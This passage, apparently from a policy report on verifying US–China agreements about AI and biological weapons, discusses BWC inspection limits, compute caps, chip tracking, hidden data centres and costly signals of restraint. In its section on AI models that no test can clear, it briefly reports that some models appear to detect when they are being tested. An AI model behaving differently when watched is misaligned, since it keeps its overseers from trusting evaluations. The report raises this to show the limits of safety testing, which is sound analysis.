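The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans hostile purposes rather than specific equipment, because peaceful and hostile laboratories can use the same machines. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends this definition because it will also cover future technology, but calls the difficulty of proving malicious intent the treaty's critical weakness. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review explains that staff can also clean up a laboratory quickly before inspectors arrive.

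The same article suggests starting with analysis from a distance. AI can read declarations and public information in many languages and look for things that do not fit together. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, lists further material, including purchasing and financial records, energy use, waste water and satellite images. Three types of evidence seem most useful:

- Publications show who works on which disease, and a sudden silence can be revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed correctly that the work had become secret.
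- Purchases could show a laboratory buying far more growth medium than its declared research needs. They would not expose a small team that bought ordinary amounts.
- Outbreaks leave genetic evidence. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano suggest using AI to search genetic and environmental samples for signs of engineering. This could identify an attack or a leak, but only after the agent had escaped.

Screening for weapons laboratories is difficult because they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software screens 10,000 laboratories, two of which are making weapons. It detects 90 per cent of weapons laboratories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 1.8 correct ones, so a flagged laboratory has less than a 2 per cent chance of making weapons. A second, independent test that is equally accurate would cut the false alarms to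 about one. But the tests may not be independent, because a vaccine laboratory can have both unusual publications and unusual orders for the same innocent reason.

A false alarm can have serious consequences. James Lewis recalls in his CEPA article that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to biological weapons. The suspicion in 1998 actually concerned a nerve gas ingredient, but Lewis's warning about false alarms still applies, because American officials never produced convincing public evidence that the plant had made weapons.

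AI makes checking cheaper. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, tested five language models on background checks of people who order DNA. Of the best model's flags, 90.2 per cent were correct, against 89.0 per cent for human experts, at roughly a tenth of the cost. The comparison covered only 41 cases, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. A company can tolerate one wrong flag in ten because it can telephone the customer, but a government needs far better evidence before it accuses a rival of breaking a treaty.

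An AI verification system needs evidence it can show to other governments. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, an article from the US National Defense University, calls for purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit and people still oversee. Few governments would accept an accusation from a system that only Washington could examine, which is a problem for Trump's 2025 proposal. Using public data would expose few secrets, but purchasing records could reveal a company's next product.

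SIPRI's *Preventing biological weapons proliferation* (2026) considers using AI in export controls and reporting, and to monitor activity inside laboratories. This monitoring would come closer to showing what people were doing, but governments that rejected inspectors may reject cameras for the same reasons.

A promise to safeguard AI models against terrorists is much easier to check. Each government can ask the other's public models dangerous questions and see how they respond. As in the stag hunt described earlier, neither government gains by breaking this promise, so the checks only need to reassure each that the other is keeping it.

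### AI models that no test can clear

No test can yet prove that an AI model is safe. If a model completes 1,000 varied tasks without misbehaving, its true failure rate could still, by the usual statistical standard, be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. This estimate assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, and some models appear to detect when they are being tested. Researchers are trying to read a model's goals directly from its internal workings, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* concludes that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

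Governments can check whether developers followed agreed procedures, but not whether the result is safe. In a shared evaluation, both sides would run the same test and compare results. A hash could also confirm that the model a company releases is the one it tested. Bessent has said he expects Washington and Beijing to share test methods.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is well prepared to check its own companies, let alone the other's. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an article on the US–China channel, that the American government's main AI testing centre has an annual budget of 15 million dollars, compared with almost 90 million for Britain's institute. China has no equivalent centre, and several ministries share the work.

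### Checking a declared training run

Limits on training are easier to check than a model's character, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from few suppliers. Several proposals rely on "compute", the amount of calculation used. One of them, the 2025 draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, envisages a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training compute and track AI chips to enforce the limit.

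*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. It separates checking the work a developer declares from looking for undeclared work. In one method, a developer declares the code and data for a training run. Inspectors repeat part of the run on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Power meters then show roughly how much calculation the whole data centre did. If the declared runs account for 240,000 days of work by one chip but the meters suggest 290,000, the developer has to explain the other 50,000.

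Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers of checking, and argue that several together would be hard to evade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of the technology, adds physical inspection, which governments could start now. The methods put different secrets at risk.

| Method | Main cost or obstacle | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Many staff, and no view between visits | Layout and security of the data centre |
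| Security features inside chips | Unsolved problems, and old chips may need replacing | The model, if a hidden flaw lets someone in |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | New devices that both sides have examined | Model and data, unless the device keeps them sealed |
| Power meters and repeated calculations | Separate trusted computers | Code and training data |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little equipment, but staff may lie or stay loyal | Anything the employee knows |
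| National intelligence | Already in use, but hard to prove to others | The accuser's sources |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors with enough access could often make up for immature technology. The obstacle would then be political rather than technical, since the US and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

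*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a less intrusive method. Equipment would monitor only the link between a data centre and the outside world, so the two sides would not need to agree on a processor they both trusted. The method does not show whether the declared work is allowed, and it cannot find a secret data centre.

Engineers have not yet shown that most of this equipment can withstand determined cheating. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get round the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks such devices and publishes the failures as well as the successes. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue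 with Beijing to prepare verification measures now, before either side wants to sign an agreement that needs them.

### Finding a hidden data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and asked how small a secret data centre would have to be to escape the checks. They think governments could track new chips, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors could also monitor the chips in known buildings and, as a last resort, cut off the power. Chips that a country already owns but does not declare are the hardest to deal with.

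The size of a data centre can be measured in H100s, a common Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that can be recognised in satellite images. A site with 1,000 has cooling that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in such images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

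Those figures assume nobody is trying to hide. A government that tried might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

The importance of a hidden site depends on the limit governments choose. An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second at best and perhaps a third of that in practice. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^24 calculations, as the 2025 draft would, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in about five weeks. Under a limit of 10^27, which two other proposals use, 10,000 hidden chips would need almost ten years. A high limit is far easier to enforce, but it allows more dangerous models, and better training methods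 keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

The September 2026 paper *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal computers hidden on the seabed. It is still unclear whether anyone could train a frontier model there.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States imposed chip restrictions that require overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Some senators want the Commerce Department to track the chips. Tracking technology could also help verify a treaty, but Beijing is unlikely to trust a system that Washington built to keep chips away from China.

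### Showing restraint without a treaty

A government can give evidence of its intentions before anyone signs an agreement. A public promise is weak evidence, because a government that planned to break it would make the same promise. Patell and Guest ask what would be more convincing in a scenario where the United States obtains AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival. The rivals might attack first, so Washington wants to persuade them that it would not use the AI in that way.

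Patell and Guest analyze several small mathematical games, and invented numbers can illustrate their main result. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 10 by exploiting its lead. If it spends 3 on a goodwill gesture, it ends up with 7 if it then attacks and −3 if it does not. Attacking is still better by 10, so the gesture does not show that the government will hold back. If it would instead forfeit a deposit worth 12 by attacking, it would lose 2 overall, so it holds back.

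One possible deposit is AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to agree to this at present. AI might also make the country so rich that losing the chips would matter little, or so strong that it could take them back. A new president might also have different intentions from the previous one.

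Less radical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and decisions to go to war. The Pentagon could also amend its directive on autonomous weapons, though a sudden change might make rivals suspect a new weapon.

None of these measures would be convincing by itself, but partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if the United States exploited its lead and 40 by going to war first. It would attack only if it thought the chance of American aggression was above 40 per cent, so measures that lowered its estimate from 50 to 35 per cent would prevent the war. They would not reduce the danger of an AI system that its own developers cannot control, since a deposit would not deter such a system.

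Smaller demonstrations are possible on all three subjects. Altmann suggests that, without any treaty, an army could give a trusted intermediary the codes from its attack records, then release the recordings if accused of an unlawful autonomous attack. In 2016 Germany let foreign experts visit a military microbiology laboratory, and *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix et al., 2025) collects many other options for openness under the BWC. An AI company could let a foreign institute test its model before release. Each of these steps is more credible than a speech because it exposes some secrets.

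### What others can see

Of the promises below, only the ban on biological weapons is legally binding. The promise about military operations is the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

| What a government promises | What others can observe | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| People take part in major military operations | The attacks, and sealed records if armies keep them | How long anyone looked, and attacks without a record |
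| Fewer large armed drones | Aircraft, bases and weapon attachments | Small drones, and software that chooses targets |
| No biological weapons | Publications, some purchases, unusual outbreaks | The purpose of work in an ordinary laboratory |
| Safeguards against terrorists' use of AI models | Answers from public models | Weaknesses that testers have not found |
| Safety tests before a model's release | Test methods, results and repeated tests | Unreleased models, and behaviour that appears only outside tests |
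| A limit on the size of training runs | Large data centres, chip production and power use | Small or well-disguised sites with undeclared chips |
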